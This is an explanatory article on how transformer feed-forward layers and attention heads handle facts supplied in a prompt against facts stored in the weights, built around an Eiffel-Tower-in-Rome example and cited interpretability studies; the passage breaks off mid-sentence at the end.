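# Feed-forward layers and the grounding of supplied facts in transformer language models

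## What feed-forward layers do, and where a model's facts come from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, which papers also call the FFN or the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately. A good deal of research connects this block with the facts a model learns in training.

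Models also get facts from the prompt. A user may paste in a contract, or a search system may fetch documents and place them before the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model should then answer from the document, and it usually does, but sometimes it gives an answer it learned in training that the document contradicts. Researchers have tried to trace this failure to particular parts of the network, and have attributed much of it to the feed-forward blocks.

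### One layer as two additions

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much interpretability research, and 4,096 in the larger Pythia-6.9B. Each block then adds something to the vector at each position without changing its length, so the vector is always the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

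Write x for the vector at some position when a layer begins. Then

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

and x_new goes on to the next layer.

The term attention(x) is shorthand, because the attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, multiplies their vectors by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. FFN(x_mid), by contrast, depends only on x_mid. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the feed-forward block as operating "only on the current position". The two equations leave out a rescaling step before each block, which *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) writes out. That step also treats each position separately, so it doesn't move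 information between tokens.

A fact stated in the prompt can therefore reach the position where the model produces its answer only through attention. A feed-forward block at an earlier position can alter the fact before an attention head moves it, and a feed-forward block at the answer position can process it after it arrives. Feed-forward blocks can "integrate" evidence from the prompt only in these two ways.

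Because each block adds its output to the stream, a vector taken from halfway up the stack mixes the outputs of every block below it, and the vector alone doesn't show how much came from attention and how much from feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some feed-forward neurons and attention heads erase information from the stream by writing its negative. So a supplied answer can lose out because a block adds a rival or because a block cancels the supplied answer.

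### Rome in the prompt, Paris in the weights

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model might continue with "Rome", a supplied fact from the prompt, or with "Paris", stored knowledge from its weights. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same whatever the prompt. Because the prompt's claim is false, an observer can tell which source the model used. If the prompt had said Paris, the answer "Paris" could have come from either source.

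The best-known work on stored facts uses the same two cities, but it stores Rome in the model's weights instead of supplying it in the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) changed a small set of a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the same Paris-to-Rome edit as its running example. The edit is good evidence about how weights hold facts, but much weaker evidence about what feed-forward blocks do with a fact supplied in the prompt.

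Meng and colleagues trace "Paris" to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which retrieve it when the model processes the last token of the subject, here "Tower". In their account, attention in later layers then carries the retrieved information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) restates the general view that feed-forward networks act as key-value memories for facts learned in training, mostly in the lower and middle layers. Attention heads can deliver either city to the answer position, so attention is involved in recalling learned facts as well as in using the prompt.

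Models give a stored answer in place of a supplied one less often than the literature on failures might suggest. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", each made from a fact that the model completed correctly when left alone. The model ranked the supplied answer above the stored one in 96% of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports similar figures for newer models. Four of the five it tested followed the prompt in roughly 94 to 100% of cases when the prompt held a single source and did nothing to call up the trained answer. The failure that needs explaining is therefore the exception in such tests, though real documents are seldom as blunt as these prompts.

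An answer other than "Paris" does not prove that the model used the prompt, either. *Three Regimes* cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which a passage was placed before a question that the model could answer unaided. Across six models, the trained answer disappeared in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question. A passage on medieval poetry can stop a model from correctly naming a film's director, even though the passage offers no alternative answer.

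### Representing a fact, binding it, answering from it

Semantic grounding is the degree to which the model's internal representation of its answer reflects the supplied facts. It describes the vectors inside the model rather than the words the model outputs.

Binding is the narrower task of representing which attribute belongs to which entity in the prompt. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a prompt in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks for Bob's city. To answer, a model must represent both the two cities, Paris and Bangkok, and the fact that Bob lives in Bangkok. The pairing is made up for the prompt, so the weights cannot contain it. It must be in the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each input.

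Adding a second sentence to the tower example shows the gap: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Colosseum is in Madrid." A model may carry both "Rome" and "Madrid" to the answer position without anything there that links Rome to the tower. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at the first mention of the tower, which comes before "Rome", cannot contain any information from that word. The link has to form at "Rome" or later.

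Feng and Steinhardt also changed the binding, or which country went with which person, while leaving both countries represented in the model. Working with a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters, they estimated the average difference between the vectors of the first and second countries in such prompts. They used it to swap whatever marked the countries as first and second, leaving the countries themselves where they were. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from 99% or more to 3% or less, and returned to 97% or more when they made the matching swap on the people as well. Using random vectors instead of the estimated ones barely changed accuracy.

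The simpler experiments, whose prompts supply only one fact, hardly test binding, because a head that copies the only city in the prompt will produce "Rome" whether or not anything ties Rome to the tower. The iPhone prompts of Ortu and colleagues are of this kind. Their 96% measures how often the model gives the prompt's answer over the one it learned in training, and it is little evidence of how well the model has understood who developed what.

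An override is any case in which a model answers from stored knowledge despite a supplied fact that contradicts it, whatever the cause. Suppose the prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the model answers "Paris". "Rome" may never have reached the answer position, or it may have arrived without being linked to the tower. The model may also have linked Rome to the tower correctly before a later contribution pushed "Paris" ahead. We can't tell which of these happened from the output alone.

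### Reading the stream early

To look further in, researchers often use the logit lens. A transformer ordinarily converts only its final vector into words: it normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer:

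LogitLens(x) = norm(x) · W_U

*What do your logits know?* (2026) explains the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream. In the tower prompt, one would track the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" by reading the vector at the final "of" after each layer.

Ortu and colleagues applied the lens at every position of their prompts. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, they found the stored attribute at the subject, where the first feed-forward block raises its average logit from 0.9 to 1.93 at the subject's second mention. They found the supplied attribute at its own position in the prompt. The result for the stored attribute agrees with Meng and colleagues on where retrieval begins, though it comes from a much smaller model and a different method.

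*CoRect* (2026) used the lens to examine 500 wrong answers and found 282 in which the correct token ranked first at some layer but lost that place before the output. In 154 of the 282, it had surfaced in the intermediate layers. In many cases the model probably represented the correct answer and then overrode it, but *CoRect* acknowledges that some of the changes in rank may be part of legitimate reasoning. Ranking first in the lens also does not establish binding.

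*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Intermediate layers may encode a feature in a different direction from the one the final step uses. The paper shows that for BLOOM 560M, the lens gives very high probability to the *input* token at many layers, which a reader could mistake for a prediction. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. The J-lens, a newer variant described in *MicroLens* (2026), uses the average rate at which the top of the stack responds to changes in a given layer. Ortu and colleagues, who use the plain logit lens, warn that it misleads most in early layers.

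### The claim about feed-forward blocks

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, offer an explanation of why models give wrong answers when the right one is in the prompt. Feed-forward representations, they write, fail to ground the supplied knowledge, "causing the model to revert to parametric memory", which is their term for stored knowledge. The explanation has three parts:

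- Feed-forward blocks take up supplied facts, so that in a successful answer the block's work includes "Rome" as well as whatever the weights hold about the tower.
- Hallucination goes with a failure of this uptake.
- Stored knowledge then takes over, and "Paris" fills the gap.

The parts need different evidence, and one can be true without the others. The first part is about what feed-forward blocks do. Reading the residual stream cannot settle it, because the stream also contains everything that attention has written, so testing it requires isolating the feed-forward contribution or intervening on it. A correlation is enough for the middle part, and Li and colleagues report one in an analysis they describe as observational.

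The order of events claimed in the last part could be reversed. Suppose a late feed-forward block adds a strong push towards "Paris". The answer vector then moves away from the supplied fact, and a measure of grounding taken near the top of the stack will be low, even though the model had been taking up "Rome" well until then. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) propose a similar account, in which late feed-forward blocks add too much stored knowledge, while attention heads that copy from the prompt miss the relevant evidence or the model loses what they retrieved.

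Papers also differ in how they use the word "hallucination". *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) avoids it because researchers have not agreed on a usage, and uses the term "ungrounded" instead. Li and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it overlaps too little with the reference answer, so both "Milan" and "Paris" would count as hallucinations. But a model that says "Milan" has not gone back to what it learned about the Eiffel Tower, so a higher rate of wrong answers is not by itself evidence that the model used stored knowledge instead of the supplied fact.

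## How a feed-forward block writes to the residual stream

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Whether the block uses supplied facts depends on what it can compute in these steps. In the standard design, the feed-forward matrices hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and attention accounts for most of the rest.

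### Keys, coefficients and values

Let x be the rescaled vector that enters the block at one position. Each row of the first matrix is a key, a vector k_i with as many entries as x. The block computes the dot product x·k_i by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product is large when x points in the key's direction and zero when the two are at right angles.

An activation function f then turns this match into a coefficient. The simplest one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version. Each key has a partner in the second matrix, a value vector v_i, which is also as long as x. The block multiplies every value vector by its coefficient and adds the sum to the residual stream:

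FFN(x) = Σ_i f(x·k_i) v_i

Some models also add a constant vector, called a bias, before applying f and another after the sum. A key, its coefficient and its value make up one unit, or neuron. GPT-2 small has 3,072 units in each of its 12 feed-forward blocks, four times the number of entries in a residual stream vector.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a feed-forward block's formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory, an older network component that retrieves stored items by similarity. The feed-forward block omits the softmax that makes a key-value memory's coefficients add up to one, so hundreds of its units can be active together without reducing each other's coefficients.

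Recent papers still use this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum with the biases included, and Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Locas*, build on the account to add new units to a model while it processes a long text. Attention also matches keys and adds up values, but, as Lu and colleagues note, it computes them from the tokens in the prompt, whereas a feed-forward block stores its keys and values in its weights.

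The unembedding is a matrix multiplication too, so one can work out each unit's effect on a word's score separately, ignoring the final rescaling. Write u_w for the column of W_U that belongs to word w. Unit i then changes the score of w by

f(x·k_i) × (v_i·u_w)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls v_i·u_w the static score, because it is the same for every prompt, and f(x·k_i) the dynamic coefficient. A positive product of the two raises the word's probability and a negative one lowers it. The prompt doesn't change the value vectors, so a supplied fact can change what the block writes only by changing the coefficients.

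### Gated blocks

LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models, among others, use a gated block, which makes two comparisons per unit:

FFN(x) = Σ_i SiLU(x·g_i) (x·k_i) v_i

Here g_i is a second learned vector, called the gate, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

A gated unit can write the negative of its value vector. If x·g_i is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, so the unit writes about 5.3v_i when x·k_i is 3 and about −5.3v_i when x·k_i is −3. A ReLU unit can't do this, because its coefficient is never negative. The same gated unit may therefore raise the score of "Rome" for one prompt and lower it for another, so a list of the words that its value vector promotes is less informative. The classic studies of keys, values and knowledge neurons all used ungated models, so their findings apply to current models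 only by analogy.

### What the keys respond to and what the values promote

In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that gave the highest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the sixteenth responded to text about television shows. Patterns in the lower nine layers mostly concerned wording, while those in the upper layers more often concerned subject matter.

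The values were harder to interpret. For each unit, the researchers took the text that most activated the key and checked whether the next word was also the value vector's top-ranked word. In layers 1 to 10, the two words almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5% of units, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

A single unit also rarely determined the top word of a whole block's output. On 4,000 sentence beginnings that the model had not seen in training, a typical input activated 10 to 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word of the block's output was not the top word of any of its units. When adding the block's output changed the top word in the stream, the new top word was usually one that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the block's output.

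This is some evidence against the idea that a single late block overrides the prompt by replacing the stream's "Rome" with its own "Paris". However, the study did not test prompts that contradicted learned facts, and several blocks pushing toward the same answer could together cause an override, even if one block rarely does so alone.

The 2022 study by Geva and colleagues looked at the top 30 words of each value vector in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2. Annotators linked 55.1% of these words to a recognisable concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. One GPT-2 vector, for example, favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". Annotators also linked 22.7% and 16% of the top words to a concept for random vectors with a similar spread of numbers. In the Wikipedia model, all the matches for random vectors were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary. The summed output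 of a whole block was much harder to interpret than the individual vectors, with only 19.7% and 11.8% of its top words linked to a concept, excluding function words and punctuation.

The same study found that words reach the top of the ranking mainly because units raise their scores, and less because units lower the scores of other words. It also found that giving more weight to just ten value vectors cut toxic output from GPT-2 by almost half. The vectors therefore affect what the model outputs, but promoting drinks or polite words is much less specific than storing a fact about a particular tower.

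### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for units tied to single facts. They used BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their score for a unit measures how much the probability P of the correct answer grows as the unit's coefficient rises from zero to its actual value m:

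Attribution = m ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the coefficient. For each prompt they kept the units that scored above a fifth of the maximum, and from these they kept the ones that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

This selection left an average of 4.13 units per fact, a number partly fixed in advance because the cut-off had been adjusted until the average lay between two and five. Facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no units. Setting a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31.17%. Changing units chosen only for their high activity had almost no effect.

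The suppression result is not fully independent of how the units were selected. As written, the integral equals the answer's probability with the unit at its normal strength minus its probability with the unit at zero, so the method selects units whose removal lowers the probability, and the experiment then removes them. A test on new text is better evidence. Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web and blanked out the answer or, in the control passages, random words. The average activation of the selected units was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned the subject alone.

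Even these units depend on the wording of the prompt. The two units for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland". Their average was 1.27 on a sentence that also named both places but called Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT they found one unit associated with "these" and "those" and another associated with "this" and "that". Setting the plural unit to zero made plural words less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. The unit seems to track which words tend to appear together, which a grammatical rule describes only approximately.

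Suppression also shifted probabilities much more often than it changed answers. In the grammar tests, it changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which in their view do not amount to knowledge.

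Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "knowledge". But under any definition, the criticism affects how to interpret an active unit. If a unit that favours "Paris" becomes active, the input has matched some learned pattern associated with "Paris", but the model has not necessarily retrieved the location of the Eiffel Tower.

### Paris and Rome with two units

A block with two ReLU units can show how a supplied fact can affect what the block writes. The first entry of the input vector measures how strongly it indicates the Eiffel Tower, and the second measures how strongly it indicates Rome. The first unit has the key k_1 = (1, 0) and a value vector v_1 that raises the score of "Paris". The second has the key k_2 = (0, 1) and a value vector v_2 that raises the score of "Rome".

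Without the supplied fact, the input at the answer position is (2, 0). The coefficients are ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(0) = 0, so the block writes

2v_1

Now put "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in the prompt, and suppose that attention to this sentence adds (0, 3). The input becomes (2, 3), and the block writes

2v_1 + 3v_2

If v_1 adds one point to the score of "Paris" and v_2 adds one point to the score of "Rome", the block on its own now puts "Rome" one point ahead, which makes "Rome" about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris" after softmax.

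The weights are the same in both cases, but what the block writes depends on the prompt, so its output is not purely stored knowledge. Measures that treat the output as stored knowledge therefore need careful interpretation. One such measure is the Parametric Knowledge Score of Sun and colleagues, which is based on how much a block changes the logit-lens distribution. In the example, 3v_2 contributes to that change along with 2v_1.

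The outcome of the example changes if attention delivers the supplied fact more weakly. If it adds only (0, 1), the block writes 2v_1 + v_2, and "Paris" stays ahead of "Rome". Unless something else in the stream favours "Rome", the result is an override, even though the Rome unit responded to the supplied fact.

Changing the first key matters just as much. With k_1 = (1, −1), the original supplied input (2, 3) gives the Paris unit a coefficient of ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, so the fact about Rome stops the block from writing the learned answer, "Paris". With k_1 = (1, 1), the coefficient rises from its original 2 to 5, so the sentence about Rome makes the block write "Paris" more strongly. In real models, keys have hundreds or thousands of entries and overlap in many ways. Each coefficient depends on both the weights and the prompt, so in general a block's output cannot be split into a stored part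 and a supplied part.

### The prompt rewritten as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence as a change to the block's weights. The prompt affects the block by changing its input, but the paper shows that a suitable change to the weights, with the input left alone, would give the same result.

Let W be the first matrix, with the keys as its rows, so that Wa is the list of matches for an input a. Suppose that the supplied fact changes the input from a to a'. The aim is to find a matrix D such that

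(W + D) a = W a'

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

D a = W(a' − a)

One matrix that satisfies this is

D = W(a' − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying it by a gives W(a' − a) times aᵀa/‖a‖², and aᵀa is the same number as ‖a‖², the squared length of a. The formula only requires that a is not zero. Every later step in the block then receives the same numbers as before, so the block writes the same vector. D has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here a.

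In the two-unit example, W is the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and a' = (2, 3), so W(a' − a) = (0, 3) and ‖a‖² = 4. The first row of D is (0, 0), and the second is 3 × (2, 0)/4 = (1.5, 0). Adding D to W leaves the first key at (1, 0) and changes the second from (0, 1) to (1.5, 1). The original input (2, 0) now produces matches of 2 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, the same as the input (2, 3) with the original weights, so the block again writes 2v_1 + 3v_2.

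In the original model, the (0, 3) from attention also stays in the residual stream alongside the block's output. Changing W doesn't restore it, so Dherin and colleagues also add a' − a to the bias at the end of the block. They repeat the procedure layer by layer. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, the outputs of the original and modified models agreed to about one part in a million.

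Current models often lack that final bias and have gated blocks. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the result to these models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They change the gate matrix and the key matrix separately, each with a rank-one formula like the one above, and make a further change near the block's output to take the place of the bias. They tested the method on Gemma 3 and Falcon models, recomputing the weights for every new token. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At 32-bit precision, the altered Gemma model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it. At the lower precision common in practice, agreement fell to 87.5% with the basic version of the method but was 100% with a more stable version.

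### Why the identity is not evidence of binding

The identity would hold whether or not the block had bound anything, so it does not show that the block has learned that the tower is in Rome. The worked example can give that impression because the altered second key makes the tower activate the Rome unit. The alteration also resembles the weight edit by Meng and colleagues, which uses a rank-one matrix too, and Dherin and colleagues themselves suggest that the feed-forward network is "a natural reservoir for context-dependent weight adaptation".

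The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model. It also holds when the model gets the answer wrong, so an override corresponds to a weight update just as a correct answer does. In the weak-attention case, where the input changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1), the formula gives a D that changes the second key to (0.5, 1), and the block writes 2v_1 + v_2, which leaves "Paris" ahead.

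GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel within each layer, so the feed-forward block doesn't receive what attention in the same layer fetches from the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues can still write the effect of that attention as a change to the feed-forward weights. So being able to write such a change doesn't show that the block received the supplied fact.

D also depends on the prompt only through a' − a. A head that copies the only city in the prompt could add the same (0, 3) for "The Colosseum is in Rome". D would then be identical, even though that prompt doesn't include the tower's location.

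D also does not behave like a fact when the question changes. Suppose a question about the Louvre, which is also in Paris, gives the input (1, 0). With the altered weights, the matches are 1 and 1.5, so the block favours "Rome" for the Louvre as well. In the original model, the block would write only v_1 if attention carried nothing from the tower sentence to this question. The exact update therefore has to be computed separately for each input. Dherin and colleagues fit a single fixed update that works approximately for many inputs, but they test it on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

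The choice of D isn't unique either. Of the matrices that work for a given input, the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. For the input (2, 0), changing the second key from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5) leaves the matches at 2 and 3, but the two versions give different matches for an input such as (0, 1). The model computes neither version, and both papers say explicitly that their updates are an equivalent description, not a step in the model's computation.

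The best argument that the updates reflect something the model has inferred from the prompt comes from an experiment by Dherin and colleagues. They gave a transformer examples of a linear function in its prompt, and separately trained its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the updates pointed in a similar direction to the weight changes from training. The updates do seem to reflect an inference for that task, but whether they do for facts in text is an open question. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to other token positions but leaves models trained on language to future work.

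Evidence of binding requires prompts that differ only in their pairings. For example, one prompt could put the tower in Rome and the Colosseum in Madrid, and another could swap the cities, with the same question after each. If attention produces the same x at the answer position for both prompts, the feed-forward block there must write the same vector for both, whatever its weights. The block can use the link between the tower and its city only if earlier computation has already encoded some information about that link in x.

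## How a fact in the prompt reaches the answer

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Colosseum is in Madrid. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has to move "Rome" from the first sentence to the final "of" and choose it over "Madrid". Attention moves this information, and researchers have studied the heads involved in some detail. Much less of this work examines what the feed-forward blocks do along the way.

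### The route through the layers

The vector at "Rome" at first represents only that word. Attention heads can then add information from earlier tokens such as "Tower", and feed-forward blocks transform the result, so after several layers the vector may represent the tower as well as the city. The same can happen at "Madrid" with the Colosseum. The prompt ends with a question about the tower.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, traced the later part of such a route in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. In one of their prompts, a toy is in box B and a medicine is in box A, and the question is which box the medicine is in. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when, in layers 11 to 16, they stopped the last position from attending to the item named in the question, and to 8% when they also blocked the token after the item. The last position therefore gets most of its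 information about what to look up from these two tokens. In the tower prompt, the second "Tower" would correspond to the item named in the question.

The last position holds a pointer to the answer before it holds the answer. To show this, the same researchers ran the model on one prompt in which Ann loves cod and another that didn't mention cod, then copied the last position's vector from the first run into the second. The model did not answer "cod" when the copied vector came from around layer 18, but it did when the vector came from the next layer.

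In this model, the supplied answer doesn't reach the last position until roughly the final third of the network, so feed-forward blocks there can't act on it before then. Feed-forward blocks at the fact's tokens can act on it much earlier. The experiments don't show what either group of blocks contributes, because blocking attention leaves every feed-forward block running, and copying a whole vector transfers the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks together.

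### How a head copies a word

An attention head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position the information could come from. Write x_t for the receiving vector and x_s for a vector at the same or an earlier position. The weight that the head gives to s, and what it then writes at t, are

weight(t, s) = softmax_s((x_t W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / √d)

output(t) = Σ_s weight(t, s) x_s W_V W_O

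where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the four W's are learned matrices. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey, separate the two halves of the computation: W_Q and W_K determine where the head reads, and W_V and W_O determine what it writes.

In a copying head, W_V W_O turns the vector at "Rome" into one that raises the score of "Rome", and it does the same for "Madrid" and many other words. Suppose the match between query and key, after division by √d, is 5 for "Rome", 2 for "Madrid" and 0 for twenty other tokens. Softmax then gives "Rome" 84% of the weight, "Madrid" 4% and each of the others about 0.6%, so the head's output mostly raises the score of "Rome".

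Earlier feed-forward blocks can change where the head attends, as well as what it copies, without writing anything at the answer position, because the head computes its keys and values from vectors that include their outputs. If a block at "Rome" changed the vector there so that the match fell from 5 to 2, each city would get 21% of the weight and the head would copy both equally.

### Retrieval heads

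In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for copying heads in Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models. They inserted a short sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asked the models about the needle. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The researchers checked that the models could not answer the questions used in the search from their training alone.

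As the model wrote its answer, the researchers noted every step at which a head gave its highest weight to a needle token and the model produced that same token. The retrieval score of a head is

score = needle tokens copied in this way / all needle tokens

averaged over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.1. Only about 3 to 6% of heads did, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the original.

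The score depends only on where a head attends, so a high-scoring head could still be writing something other than the word it attends to. Masking the heads is a better test of their effect. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, the models tended to give part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. With more retrieval heads masked, the models made up fluent answers, such as going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy score by up to 23.1%.

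This is good evidence that models rely on a small group of heads to bring supplied text into an answer. It is weaker evidence about whether supplied text overrides what a model has learned, because the model had learned no specific answer that competed with the needles. Masking the heads also had little effect when the model answered exam questions without writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues suppose that the model then draws on knowledge in its feed-forward layers, but they did not test this because they masked only attention heads.

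Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, scored heads separately for each token, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The overlap between the sets of heads for consecutive tokens (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.28, which means two sets of 13 would share fewer than six heads.

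The overlap with a fixed list of the 20 best heads was 0.35, which corresponds to about nine of the 13 active heads. Because the two sets differ in size, the score would be only 0.65 even if the list contained all 13. A fixed list therefore covers most of the copying at a typical token but misses heads that matter at particular tokens.

For each token, Lin and colleagues also ran the model once to see which heads copied, then masked those heads and generated the token again. This reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because it picks heads that already attend to the word the model is about to produce. But when they masked up to 20 such heads per token, accuracy fell to zero even though several heads from the fixed list began copying in their place.

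Choosing heads token by token did not help every model. Lin and colleagues used five heads at a time to select which parts of a text a model could see when answering questions. Choosing these heads for each token, instead of using a fixed set, raised Llama-3.1-8B's word-overlap score from 0.51 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed set, at 0.54 against 0.50, and the other three models gained less than 0.02. Lin and colleagues picked the heads with an "MLP probe", a separate classifier they trained, not one of the model's feed-forward blocks. Their masking experiments, like those of Wu and colleagues, did not alter the feed-forward blocks.

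### Binding vectors

A retrieval head can copy "Rome" or "Madrid" equally well, so something has to direct it to the right one. Feng and Steinhardt studied this with their prompts about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They ran LLaMA-30B on a second prompt with different people and countries. Then, at every layer, they replaced the residual-stream vectors at "France" with those at the first country in the second prompt. They held the vectors at the other names and countries fixed.

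When asked about Alice, the model favoured the imported country's capital, and its answer about Bob did not change. When the researchers also imported the first person's vectors, the model answered a question about that new person with the imported country's capital. Asked about Alice, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates. Changing the position information so that the two people traded places in the text had almost no effect on the answers.

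These results suggest that each vector contains a word's content plus a tag shared with its partner. Feng and Steinhardt call the tag a binding ID and propose that the model simply adds it. Applied to the tower prompt, this would give

z(Tower) = f(Tower) + b(1), z(Rome) = g(Rome) + c(1)

z(Colosseum) = f(Colosseum) + b(2), z(Madrid) = g(Madrid) + c(2)

where f and g represent content, b tags landmarks and c tags cities. "Tower" can carry the tag even though "Rome" comes later, because the tag only has to mark it as the first landmark. The researchers' tag swap, which reversed who lived where, fits this account.

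Tags from one kind of prompt also worked in others. With three people and three countries, the model reached 88% accuracy with tags from prompts of the same kind, 80% with tags from prompts about fruit, and 71% with tags from prompts about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, which is about chance. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%, and in one question-answering task the model used a method that didn't rely on these tags.

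Feng and Steinhardt changed whole residual-stream vectors and did not test feed-forward blocks separately. They also state that they studied how the vectors store information, not how the model constructs them. Their results therefore don't show whether attention, feed-forward blocks, or both write the tags.

### Finding the right pair

Longer lists show that models rely only partly on tags for order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave models up to 20 groups of linked items and again copied the last position's vector between runs. In their simplest example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks about Tim. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks about Ann. If the vector copied from the second run into the first means "the second person", the model should answer the first prompt with "jam". It should answer "ale"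 if the vector means "Ann", and "pie" if the vector points directly to that word.

They found all three kinds of pointer (positional, lexical and reflexive) in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. The lexical pointer mattered most when the answer came last in its group, as "Rome" does in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The reflexive pointer mattered more than the lexical one when the answer came first, as in "Which landmark is in Rome?", because the vector at "Tower" cannot contain information about "Rome", which comes later.

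The three combine in a simple formula for the score of the candidate in group i:

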